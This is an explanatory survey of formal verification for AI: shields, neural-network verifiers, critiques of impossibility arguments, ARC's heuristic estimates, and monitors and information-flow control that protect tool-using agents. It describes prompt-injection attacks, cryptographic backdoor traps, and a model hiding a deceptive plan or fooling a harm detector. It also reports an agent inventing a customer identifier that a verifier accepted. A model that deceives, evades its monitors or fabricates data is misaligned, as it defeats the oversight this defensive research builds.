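Shielding added at most 15 per cent to the computing time. The shields required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or needed only a trivial hint, and an experienced user could finish each of the others in under an hour. But somebody first had to write the equations and find the invariants. Fully automatic methods avoid this work, but Feng and colleagues argue that those that analyse the system as it runs mostly give guarantees for only a limited time ahead, and that those that divide continuous motion into cells lose precision.

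The guarantees get weaker when a computer has to learn the model from data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield from recorded data and proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield allows meets a chosen level of safety. With δ at 0.01, up to one data set in a hundred could produce a faulty shield. In deep reinforcement learning, where agents use large neural networks, *RECREG* (2026) reports that its method reliably reduces violations but doesn't report that it eliminates them.

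A shield can also improve performance. In a grid world from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to avoid an adversary. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learned to escape. In another world, where the floor was slippery, an unshielded agent ended up with a reasonable score even though it kept sliding into lava, so the score alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

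### Does certainty trade against scope?

In every example so far, someone obtained certainty by narrowing the problem. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposed that this is a general law. For an AI system M, he wrote

C(M) · S(M) ≤ k

C(M) is the system's certainty, which is 1 minus its highest probability of error on any input. S(M) is its scope, the sum of the Kolmogorov complexities of its set of inputs and its set of outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a set is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of it. The constant k lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for all "sufficiently expressive" systems. If the conjecture held, a system that never errs could have a scope of at most k, and any system with a wider scope would have some probability of error that no engineering could remove.

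Floridi offered this as an open question and suspected it was an empirical regularity rather than a theorem. He pointed to related results, including the undecidability of verification in general and the finding that no learning method is best at every task. These results make the idea plausible but don't imply the formula.

*No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) disproves the formula for both standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity. In the version where each program must mark its own end, every description takes at least 1 bit, so S(M) is at least 2. For a system that never errs, the product is then also at least 2, which is more than k. Even a pocket calculator for single digits, Floridi's own example of a narrow and certain system, violates the formula. For the other version, Immediato picks a finite set of outputs of any complexity he likes and fixes a correct answer for each input.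 A machine that gives exactly those answers has perfect certainty, and its scope can be made arbitrarily large. Raising k wouldn't fix the formula, because the same construction can exceed any constant.

The machine in this counterexample only has to reproduce a finite list of answers fixed in advance, and open-ended work has no such list. So the disproof doesn't refute the informal idea that specifications and world models get harder to write as a domain grows. Kolmogorov complexity was also a poor measure of that difficulty. The set of all texts of up to a million characters has low complexity because its description is very short, but few people would call it a narrow domain.

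Shields suggest that whether safety can be proved depends more on how broad the claim is than on how broad the agent is. The tank's controller could be a language model that reads weather forecasts and customers' emails in any language, and the proof about the tank's level would not change. Proving that the controller treats customers fairly would require a far richer specification, and the 108 checks would not help.

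Floridi recommends a similar design, with a small verified core surrounded by learned components that handle messy data. He describes a self-driving car with a verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets the camera images. The controller's proof assumes that the controller receives the correct distance to the obstacle, and that distance comes from the network.

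## Can the behaviour of a trained neural network be proved?

Software can prove narrow facts about many trained neural networks, including one with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The braking controller in Floridi's self-driving car depends on facts of this kind. No one has proved such facts about frontier language models.

A typical claim is that for every input in a region X, the output lies in a set Y. X might be all the images that differ from one photograph of a stop sign by at most one brightness level in each pixel, and Y all the outputs that mean "stop sign". X contains far too many images to test one by one, so a verifier has to cover all of them at once.

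### Bounding a two-neuron network

Most networks that people verify are built from ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with two of them:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 1)
y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose x is the acceleration a driver asks for, from −2 to 2, and y is the acceleration the motor delivers. The specification is that y never exceeds 1.2. It holds because y is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. A verifier can't graph the output of a large network, so it computes bounds layer by layer.

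The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Since x lies between −2 and 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. These bounds on y are correct but too loose to prove the specification. y could reach 2 only if h₁ were 2 and h₂ were 0, which no value of x produces.

A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line in x. Over this range h₁ is never above x/2 + 1, and h₂ is never below (x − 1)/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

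y ≤ (x/2 + 1) − (x − 1)/2 = 1.5

The x terms cancel because the lines record that both neurons depend on the same input. But 1.5 is still above 1.2.

The verifier now branches by splitting the range at x = 0. In the lower half both neurons are 0, so y is 0. In the upper half h₁ is exactly x and h₂ is at least x − 1, so y is at most 1. Both halves meet the specification, which completes the proof. If one half had remained unsettled, the verifier would have split it again or searched it for a counterexample.

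Each split fixes whether a neuron is on or off, so a network with 300 ReLUs could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In practice, the verifier can use good bounds to prove that many neurons can't change state within the region, so it doesn't have to split on them.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the best-known early success, verified networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft about collisions. The prototype uses 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network has five inputs that describe the state of the two aircraft and five outputs that score the possible advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

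Reluplex solves the linear parts of the network first and deals with the ReLUs only when necessary. As *DeepSafe* (2017) explains, it can often ignore many of them. This let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. The problem is this hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 for false or 1 for true, the neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when the clause "a or b or not c" fails and 0 when it holds. With one such neuron per clause, their outputs sum to 0 exactly when the variables solve the puzzle, and a few more neurons can rule out values between 0 and 1. A verifier that always worked quickly could therefore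 solve every such puzzle quickly.

Checks on ACAS Xu have become faster despite this hardness. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By July 2026 three tools could settle all 186 standard checks within 116 seconds each, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The property held in 139 checks, and in the other 47 the tools found inputs for which the network breaks it.

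### What the 2026 competition solved

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of them. It combines straight-line bounds with branching, much as in the example above. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
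| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate is weak evidence about networks in general, because entrants proposed many of the problems and voted on which ones to include. Some sets also leave out easy cases on purpose.

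The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every property of VGG-16 and left more than a third of the transformer problems unsolved. The winner had more time per problem on VGG-16, and some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel vary. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

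The proofs also do not establish whether the network is accurate. The two transformers classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Their proofs cover changes of at most one brightness level per colour value, which a person would not notice.

Verifiers make mistakes too. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave only one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that set contains almost no cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof there could easily go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

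### Training a network so that it can be verified

Developers can make a network easier to verify by using certified training. During training, the computer calculates bounds like those above for each image and penalises the network when the bounds allow a wrong answer. This adjusts the network's weights for verification as well as for the task.

Training networks this way makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, classified 84 per cent of the test photographs correctly. The verifier proved that 66 per cent would stay correct under any change of up to two brightness levels per colour value. For changes of up to eight levels, the figures for a similar network were 57 and 35 per cent. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of these photographs correctly, but without this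 guarantee.

Computing time also limits what can be proved. With 1,000 seconds per photograph, the verifier ran out of time on 7 per cent of cases for the first network and 14 per cent for a wider version. The wider network was slightly more accurate, but its proved accuracy was lower.

### Does *The Alignment Trap* rule this out?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) uses a set of theorems to argue that safe, highly capable AI faces fundamental barriers. Two of the arguments, which concern verification directly, are that checking that a system is safe is too hard and that safe systems are so rare that training will never find one.

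The first argument rests on a theorem that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. This is the complement of the *Reluplex* result, because if finding a counterexample is NP-complete, proving that none exists is coNP-complete. As with Rice's theorem, the limit applies to methods meant for every network, and certified training aims to produce networks that are easier to verify. Even some networks that encode logic puzzles can be verified. The 2026 competition included 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all.

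Yao anticipates this reply and defends worst-case analysis, arguing that a capable AI will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand a proof covering every input. But the hardness theorem is about the worst case over networks, and developers can discard any network for which their verifier gives no answer.

The theorem also extends to small error rates, but only those below the smallest non-zero rate the system can have, which is about 1 in 2^m for inputs of m bits. Yao claims that a required error rate of one in a billion falls within this range for any sufficiently complex system. This is wrong, because the range shrinks as m grows, and one in a billion lies above it once inputs have more than about 30 bits. If the inputs come from a known distribution, roughly 3 billion random tests without a failure would support that rate with 95 per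 cent confidence, whatever the size of the network. Running that many tests is possible but takes a lot of computation, and it gives no protection against someone who picks inputs deliberately.

A stronger theorem in the same paper is that someone can plant a trap in a system, so that it misbehaves only when the input matches a secret cryptographic key, and that detecting the trap is as hard as breaking the cryptography. A sound verifier would have to return "unknown" for such a system. The result matters to anyone who gets a model from a supplier they don't trust.

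The paper claims that robustly safe ReLU networks have "measure zero", which means that a network with randomly chosen parameters has zero probability of being safe. The two-neuron network is a counterexample. If every weight and bias in it changes by up to 0.01, the output still never exceeds 1.10, well within the limit of 1.2, so the networks around it form a block of safe networks with positive volume. The proof sketch assumes that a tiny change can always make a safe network unsafe, but this is true only of networks right at the limit. The paper's own experiment also conflicts with the theorem. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) were below its danger threshold, but there should have been none if safe policies had measure zero.

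A second rarity theorem assumes that exactly one behaviour is safe. With 4-bit inputs and yes-or-no outputs, there are 65,536 possible behaviours, so one in 65,536 is safe. But if safety only requires a particular answer to one dangerous input, half of all behaviours are safe. The rarity of safe behaviours is a weak objection in any case, because neither engineers nor training algorithms choose behaviours at random.

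### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Bound propagation makes no use of the algorithm a network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work out that algorithm by studying the network's internal parts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) asked whether such knowledge could shorten proofs. They trained very small one-layer transformers to name the largest number in a list, then proved lower bounds on how often the networks are right.

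For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, brute force means running the network on all 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. The network works by giving the largest number the most attention and then copying it, and someone who knows this can bound the two steps separately. How much more attention one number gets than another depends largely on the pair, and there are only 4,096 pairs. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding led to proofs that needed less computation, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a general way to grade explanations, where a good explanation should yield a strong guarantee from a short proof.

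The approach had trouble with whatever the explanation leaves out. If 100 small leftover terms can each shift a score by up to 0.01 in either direction, a proof has to allow for all of them shifting it the same way, for a total of 1. If their directions were random, the typical total would be about 0.1. Such errors compound through the network, and Gross and colleagues call them a key obstacle. They also made little progress in shortening the part of the proof about copying. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about the typical case.

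### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is pursuing that weaker kind of guarantee. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the aim is to analyse a model's structure, instead of running the model on random inputs, to estimate how often it will do something catastrophic.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, random tests would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities with about 3 million runs and multiply them. But the conditions might not be independent. If the same unusual input triggers all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have to rule this out, whereas someone making a heuristic argument presumes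 independence until there is a reason to doubt it.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the network, that an algorithm can use to make such estimates at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The explanation needn't make sense to a person.

So far, the strongest results are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output when its inputs follow a bell curve. For the two-neuron network, if x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a standard formula gives an average of 0.40 for h₁ and 0.08 for h₂, so y averages 0.32. In larger networks, the neurons are correlated and their values no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method passes approximate averages, correlations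 and finer corrections from layer to layer.

Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of fixed depth and a small enough error target, the method is more efficient than sampling by a factor that grows with the network's width. In tests with 256 neurons per layer, it was about 1,000 times more efficient with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 random tests, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent. That many random tests would almost always have missed the event.

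Trained networks remain an open problem, because training creates the kind of structure that the method assumes is absent. Wu and colleagues think a solution will probably need a record of how training shaped the weights. A critic in the forum discussion *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that an explanation of a model's good performance could omit a hidden plan to deceive its developers, because the plan may contribute nothing to that performance. Someone at ARC replied in 2026 that the group now has clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

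In *Returning to ARC*, the group's returning executive director estimates about a 10 per cent chance that it will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. One gap the post describes is that nobody can use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it solves randomly generated maths problems, although anyone can measure that rate.

### Why language models have no such proofs

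Size is one reason. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, while frontier models are thought to have trillions. The competition's transformers, the type of network used for language models, were tiny, with two or three layers and a simplified design. Researchers have begun to work on larger transformers, but even with a method that scaled well, they would still need a claim to prove.

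For images, a claim about small changes in brightness is easy to write down. Text has no obvious equivalent, since a small edit such as adding "not" can greatly change a sentence's meaning. One of the competition's sentence classifiers is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. To work around the problem, a separate language model turns each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks every point in the smallest box that contains them all. The proof covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

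The output is even harder to specify. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, and that making it safe would require the same list. This is too strong in general, since the designers of ACAS Xu could write ten useful properties without listing everything a good pilot knows. The argument is much stronger for a language model, because whether a paragraph about drug doses is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next. A second neural network could serve as the definition of harm, but the proof would inherit all of that network's mistakes. ARC acknowledges that a clever enough model might learn to fool such a detector.

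The lack of a formal definition of harmful text is a more basic obstacle than the size of the network. With a reliable formal test for harmful text, developers could filter the outputs of a model of any size, as Melo and colleagues proposed. Proofs about the network itself would then mainly show how rarely the filter is needed. Some narrow tests exist, such as "the output never contains this password", but a model can pass that test and still reveal the password by printing it backwards.

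## What can be guaranteed for language-model agents that use tools?

Designers can guarantee that a language-model agent never makes certain tool calls, and that certain data never flows directly to certain places, without proving anything about the model. A tool is a function the model can request, such as sending an email or cancelling a booking. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and ordinary software decides whether to run it. Tool calls have a definite form, so a program can check details such as the recipient or amount, whereas nobody has a formal definition of harmful text. Designers can therefore treat the model's requests as untrusted and prove properties of the small component that carries them out, much as they do with a shield around a controller.

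*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of language-model agents that use tools and divides the work into three stages. Specification turns a requirement into a formal rule, verification checks whether the agent's plan obeys it, and enforcement intervenes when the plan doesn't.

### A monitor for one rule

Suppose an office agent must not send external email without approval after it reads a private file. This rule doesn't specify how long an approval lasts, so assume each approval covers one email and lapses if the agent reads another private file. A monitor between the model and its tools then needs to store only which of three states it is in.

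| State | Agent reads a private file | User approves | Agent tries to send an external email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Go to Locked | Stay in Open | Send it, stay in Open |
| Locked | Stay in Locked | Go to Approved | Block it, stay in Locked |
| Approved | Go to Locked | Stay in Approved | Send it, go to Locked |

The monitor starts in Open, and the agent emails a supplier. The agent then reads the payroll file, which moves the monitor to Locked. If a web page tricks the agent into emailing the payroll to a stranger, the monitor blocks the email. If the user approves an email to the accountant, the monitor lets one email out and then locks again.

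The proof is also by induction. The monitor is in Open only if the agent has never read a private file. It is in Approved only if the user has given an approval since both the latest private file and the latest external email. Each of the nine cells preserves both conditions, so the rule holds for any model and any number of steps. The proof assumes that every email passes through the monitor, that private files are labeled correctly, and that the model can't forge an approval.

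Under this rule, the user may approve the email to the accountant, and the agent may then send a different one to the stranger. A better monitor would store the approved text and recipient and compare them with what the agent tries to send. The rule also blocks even an email about lunch after the agent has read the payroll, but lets the agent paste the payroll into a web form.

### Following the data

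Information-flow control labels data and carries the labels along as the agent uses it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, FIDES. One label lists who may read a piece of data, and another records whether it comes from a trusted source. If Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document, and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a summary of both. The summary counts as trusted only if both documents do.

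The software checks these labels before each tool call. A message may go only to people allowed to read everything in it. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the model chose it based on trusted data. This check is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read.

Anything a language model reads can affect its later output, so a single untrusted email would make all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool unread, or ask a second model, which has no tools, to extract something from it. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker one bit of influence over the planner, whereas free text could contain new instructions. Designers can choose to let the planner act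 on yes-or-no answers but not on free text.

Costa and colleagues proved a property called explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data never flows directly into anything an outsider can see. The theorem doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent books a follow-up appointment only when a medical test is positive, anyone who sees the booking learns the result, even though the booking contains no text from the test. Twenty such yes-or-no choices could distinguish about a million possible secrets. A stronger property would rule out such leaks, but Costa and colleagues think it is too restrictive because it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent reads something secret.

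FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with hidden attacks. In the reported results, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its checks switched on. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the ordinary agent completed 84 per cent of tasks on average across the four settings. With the checks added, it completed 42 per cent, while FIDES completed 50 per cent. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Some failures will remain with any model, because several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file, which the checks are designed to prevent.

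Systems like this usually assume that the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trustworthy, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states. So they protect against malicious data much better than against a malicious model. If the planner initiates a harmful payment after reading only trusted data, the payment passes the check.

### Checking a plan before it runs

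A monitor that only blocks actions can't enforce liveness properties, such as a requirement that every incident ticket eventually be resolved. It can stop the agent from finishing while a ticket is open, but it can't make the agent resolve the ticket. Software that checks the entire plan in advance can reject a plan that would leave a ticket open.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, separates the plan from untrusted data. One model sees the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An isolated model reads the untrusted material and can only fill in values. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine, and a model checker searches every path through the machine for a violation.

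In one example, a plan reads a chat channel, has the isolated model extract Bob's email address, and sends a message to that address. The address comes from untrusted text, so the plan breaks a rule that recipients must be trusted. The model checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planner uses it to write a new plan. The checker lets every loop repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans, but it doesn't miss violations that need many repetitions.

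Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts and, for each rule, an unsafe plan that breaks it. Their checker caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because they chose rules that CaMeL wasn't built to express.

One of the rules requires human approval before the agent cuts a computer off from the network. The formal version requires only that the plan has already called the tool that requests approval. The example plan that passes the check calls this tool and then disconnects the computer without checking the answer. The verified rule therefore gives people control only if the tool itself stops the plan when they say no.

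The method also needs a complete plan. According to Dantas and colleagues, most deployed agents work out their plans as they go, so the software can check only one or a few steps at a time.

### Where the rules come from

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, suggest finding rules with STPA, a hazard analysis method from aviation and other high-risk industries. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why. No attacker is involved, and every tool works correctly.

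The analysis starts by listing the people affected and what each of them values, such as privacy for the user and prompt notice for colleagues. It then identifies which behaviours of the system could cause a loss of these things and turns them into requirements. The two formal rules produced here are that an email must not contain event details private to people other than its recipient, and that every change to an event must be followed directly by one email to each attendee.

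To enforce such rules, the software needs a description of what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues propose labeling every tool with its permissions (for example, read-only or read and write), the confidentiality of its data, and how far its output can be trusted. Designers can then forbid some flows, require others, allow the harmless ones automatically, and have the software ask the user about the rest. Asking about every flow would be worse, because people stop reading requests when they see too many.

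Doshi and colleagues modelled this design in Alloy, a tool that checks every possible run up to a fixed length. Alloy soon found a run that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but it found no leak when they were included, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This is strong evidence that short runs of the model don't leak private data, but it doesn't prove the same for longer runs. Doshi and colleagues also hadn't yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

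Somebody still has to write the rules in a formal language, and if the translation is wrong, a verifier can produce a valid proof of the wrong property. Language models have been unreliable at this translation. Dantas and colleagues report results from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions of tasks into a planning language called PDDL. GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid 96.1 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 per cent of the time. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right 34.2 per cent of the time.

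These figures come from old models and concern planning problems rather than safety rules. A narrower task also gives better results. Nikolaou and colleagues had a small model choose from ten fixed forms of requirement, and ordinary code then converted its choices into logic. The model identified exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of 97 tasks. This test is less demanding than getting the whole meaning right, and the model still failed it on about one task in eight.

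### Does blocking unsafe actions stop agents finishing their work?

Monitoring can make agents safer without giving a guarantee. Dantas and colleagues cite ProbGuard, which learns from past runs how likely an agent is to behave unsafely and intervenes early. In one study of household agents, it cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent, leaving about a third of it, while the agents still completed 80.4 per cent of their tasks.

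In one study covered by the review, software blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this result the verifier tax, and take it as evidence that agents look for other unsafe routes when software blocks the first one.

The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), doesn't show that blocking caused the low figure. It tested two small models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The table compares agents without a verifier with agents whose verifier knew the safety rules. "Safe success" is the percentage of tasks completed correctly without breaking a rule.

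| Model and setting | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Safe success was close to zero without a verifier, and adding one left it the same or slightly higher. Agents with a verifier used at least twice as many tokens as those without one.

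Unlike the monitor above, the verifier was the same language model with a different prompt. After it rejected three proposals in a row, the software carried out the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 runs. The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one case a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. A language model reading the conversation can easily miss this. Sah and colleagues propose a check in ordinary code that rejects any identifier the agent didn't get from an earlier lookup, but they didn't test it.

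In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested checks written in code. They examined 126 requirements for three agents: a customer-service agent, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. Language models had written the medical requirements. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74 per cent), and 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as refusing to cancel a flight that has already left. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks. The checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed as many tasks as before or more. Hong and colleagues suggest that a clear refusal leads the agent to try again in a permitted way. Similarly, Dantas and colleagues report that the Agent-C system raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and its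 task success from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent by generating a permitted action in place of each forbidden one.

How much blocking limits what an agent can do seems to depend mostly on what the rules forbid and whether the agent has a permitted way to finish the task. FIDES's checks rule out whole categories of task, while a ban on cancelling departed flights rules out almost nothing a customer should be able to do.

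All these numbers may change. Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for seven of nine main claims, including the translation result and the verifier tax, as "very low", the lowest grade, which means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. One person did the original screening for the review, and a later check found ten relevant studies that the screening had missed.

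### What permitted actions can still do

A proof about a monitor covers the actions and data flows that the monitor's designers listed, but it does not cover the effects of the actions that the monitor allows. For example, a medical assistant with permission to read a patient's record and reply to the patient can obey every rule about access and confidentiality and still recommend a dangerous dose. FIDES has the same limitation. An attacker can send an email that instructs the isolated model to produce an empty summary, and the agent will then send that summary to the right person with the correct labels.

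Hong and colleagues couldn't enforce some requirements in code, including that the agent not make up information, that it keep to a certain tone, and that it use common sense about what a customer is asking for. Designers can sometimes substitute a cruder rule that code can enforce. For example, software can't reliably tell whether a customer has asked for compensation, but it can withhold compensation until the customer types that exact word, although this makes the service worse.

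Rules are also much easier to write for a narrow agent. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of safety tests for agents. Only five stated checkable rules for the agent's behaviour in general, and all five were for agents with a specific job, while none of the 55 sets for general-purpose agents did. An airline agent has a few dozen tools, and someone can go through them one by one. A general-purpose agent may have permission to run any code it writes, and by Rice's theorem no monitor can correctly decide for every program whether it is safe. Designers can run the code in a sealed environment and check what leaves it, but then they need rules for everything that might leave.

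## Does a proof about a model hold in the physical world?

A proof about a model holds in the physical world only if the model allows for everything the world does. The proof can't establish that, so somebody has to check by measuring. The office agent's monitor needed very little measurement, because its model contained only emails, files and approvals. Some researchers want proofs that cover much more, including power grids, laboratories and machines designed by a superhuman AI.

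### The case for proof at large scale

Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. They expect a hostile AGI to find and exploit the weak point in any system that has no proof of safety. But no AI, however clever, can prove a false theorem, and checking a proof is easy. One checker for ordinary mathematics takes about 300 lines of code. People could therefore require an untrusted AI to attach a proof to everything it proposes, and reject any proposal whose proof fails.

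They want hardware to enforce this. In one scenario, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA, and spread it with drones. With provably safe infrastructure, the design software, data centre, DNA synthesiser and drones would each work only if given a proof of safety.

The point about false theorems is correct, but a theorem about a chip is about a description of the chip. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells. In the usual model of memory, reading one cell never changes another, so a proof in that model would rule the attack out. Tegmark and Omohundro propose proving things about the hardware as well, using a model of its physics. This removes some gaps, but somebody still has to check the physical model against real chips.

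### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, presents a broader and more cautious programme. It calls a system "guaranteed safe" if a verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets a specification, relative to a world model. The guarantee can be a proof that a violation never happens, an upper bound on its probability, or an estimate that would converge to such a bound with enough computation.

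They argue that tests alone are too weak for dangerous systems, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

Each part of the scheme comes in levels, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
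|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: causal models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof people can read |

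Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling the sensors rigorously and nearby people loosely. The cart's specification is at level 3. A rule that the cart's software never sends the motor a command above 1 could reach level 5 for the world model, because the rule concerns only the software's output and holds whatever the track is like.

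To allow for uncertainty, the world model can return a set of probability distributions for each action instead of a single one. Suppose the cart's brakes fail on between 1 and 2 stops in 10,000, and nobody knows the exact rate. The verifier uses the worst case, 2 in 10,000, so over 100 stops with independent failures, the chance of at least one brake failure is at most about 2 per cent. If people may also step onto the track, and nobody can give a probability for that, the model can treat it as possible at any moment. The specification must then hold whatever they do.

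The model itself may still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction for a proof that covers n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that always meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model has a probability ε of failing to match the physical world at each step, independently of other steps, the probability that it holds for all n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this is 99.9 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for a million, which a controller making ten decisions a second reaches in about 28 hours. If the proof limits the probability of harm within the model to δ, the total risk is at most δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

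The calculation is sound, but ε has to come from measurement or judgement, and it has to hold in the situations the agent will bring about. An AI that searches for the best plan according to a model may favour plans that look good only because the model is wrong, so an error rate measured in ordinary use could be far too low.

### Do proofs say anything about the world?

Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of this programme in 2024. His first objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and that any guarantee about a physical system is really about a rough approximation of it.

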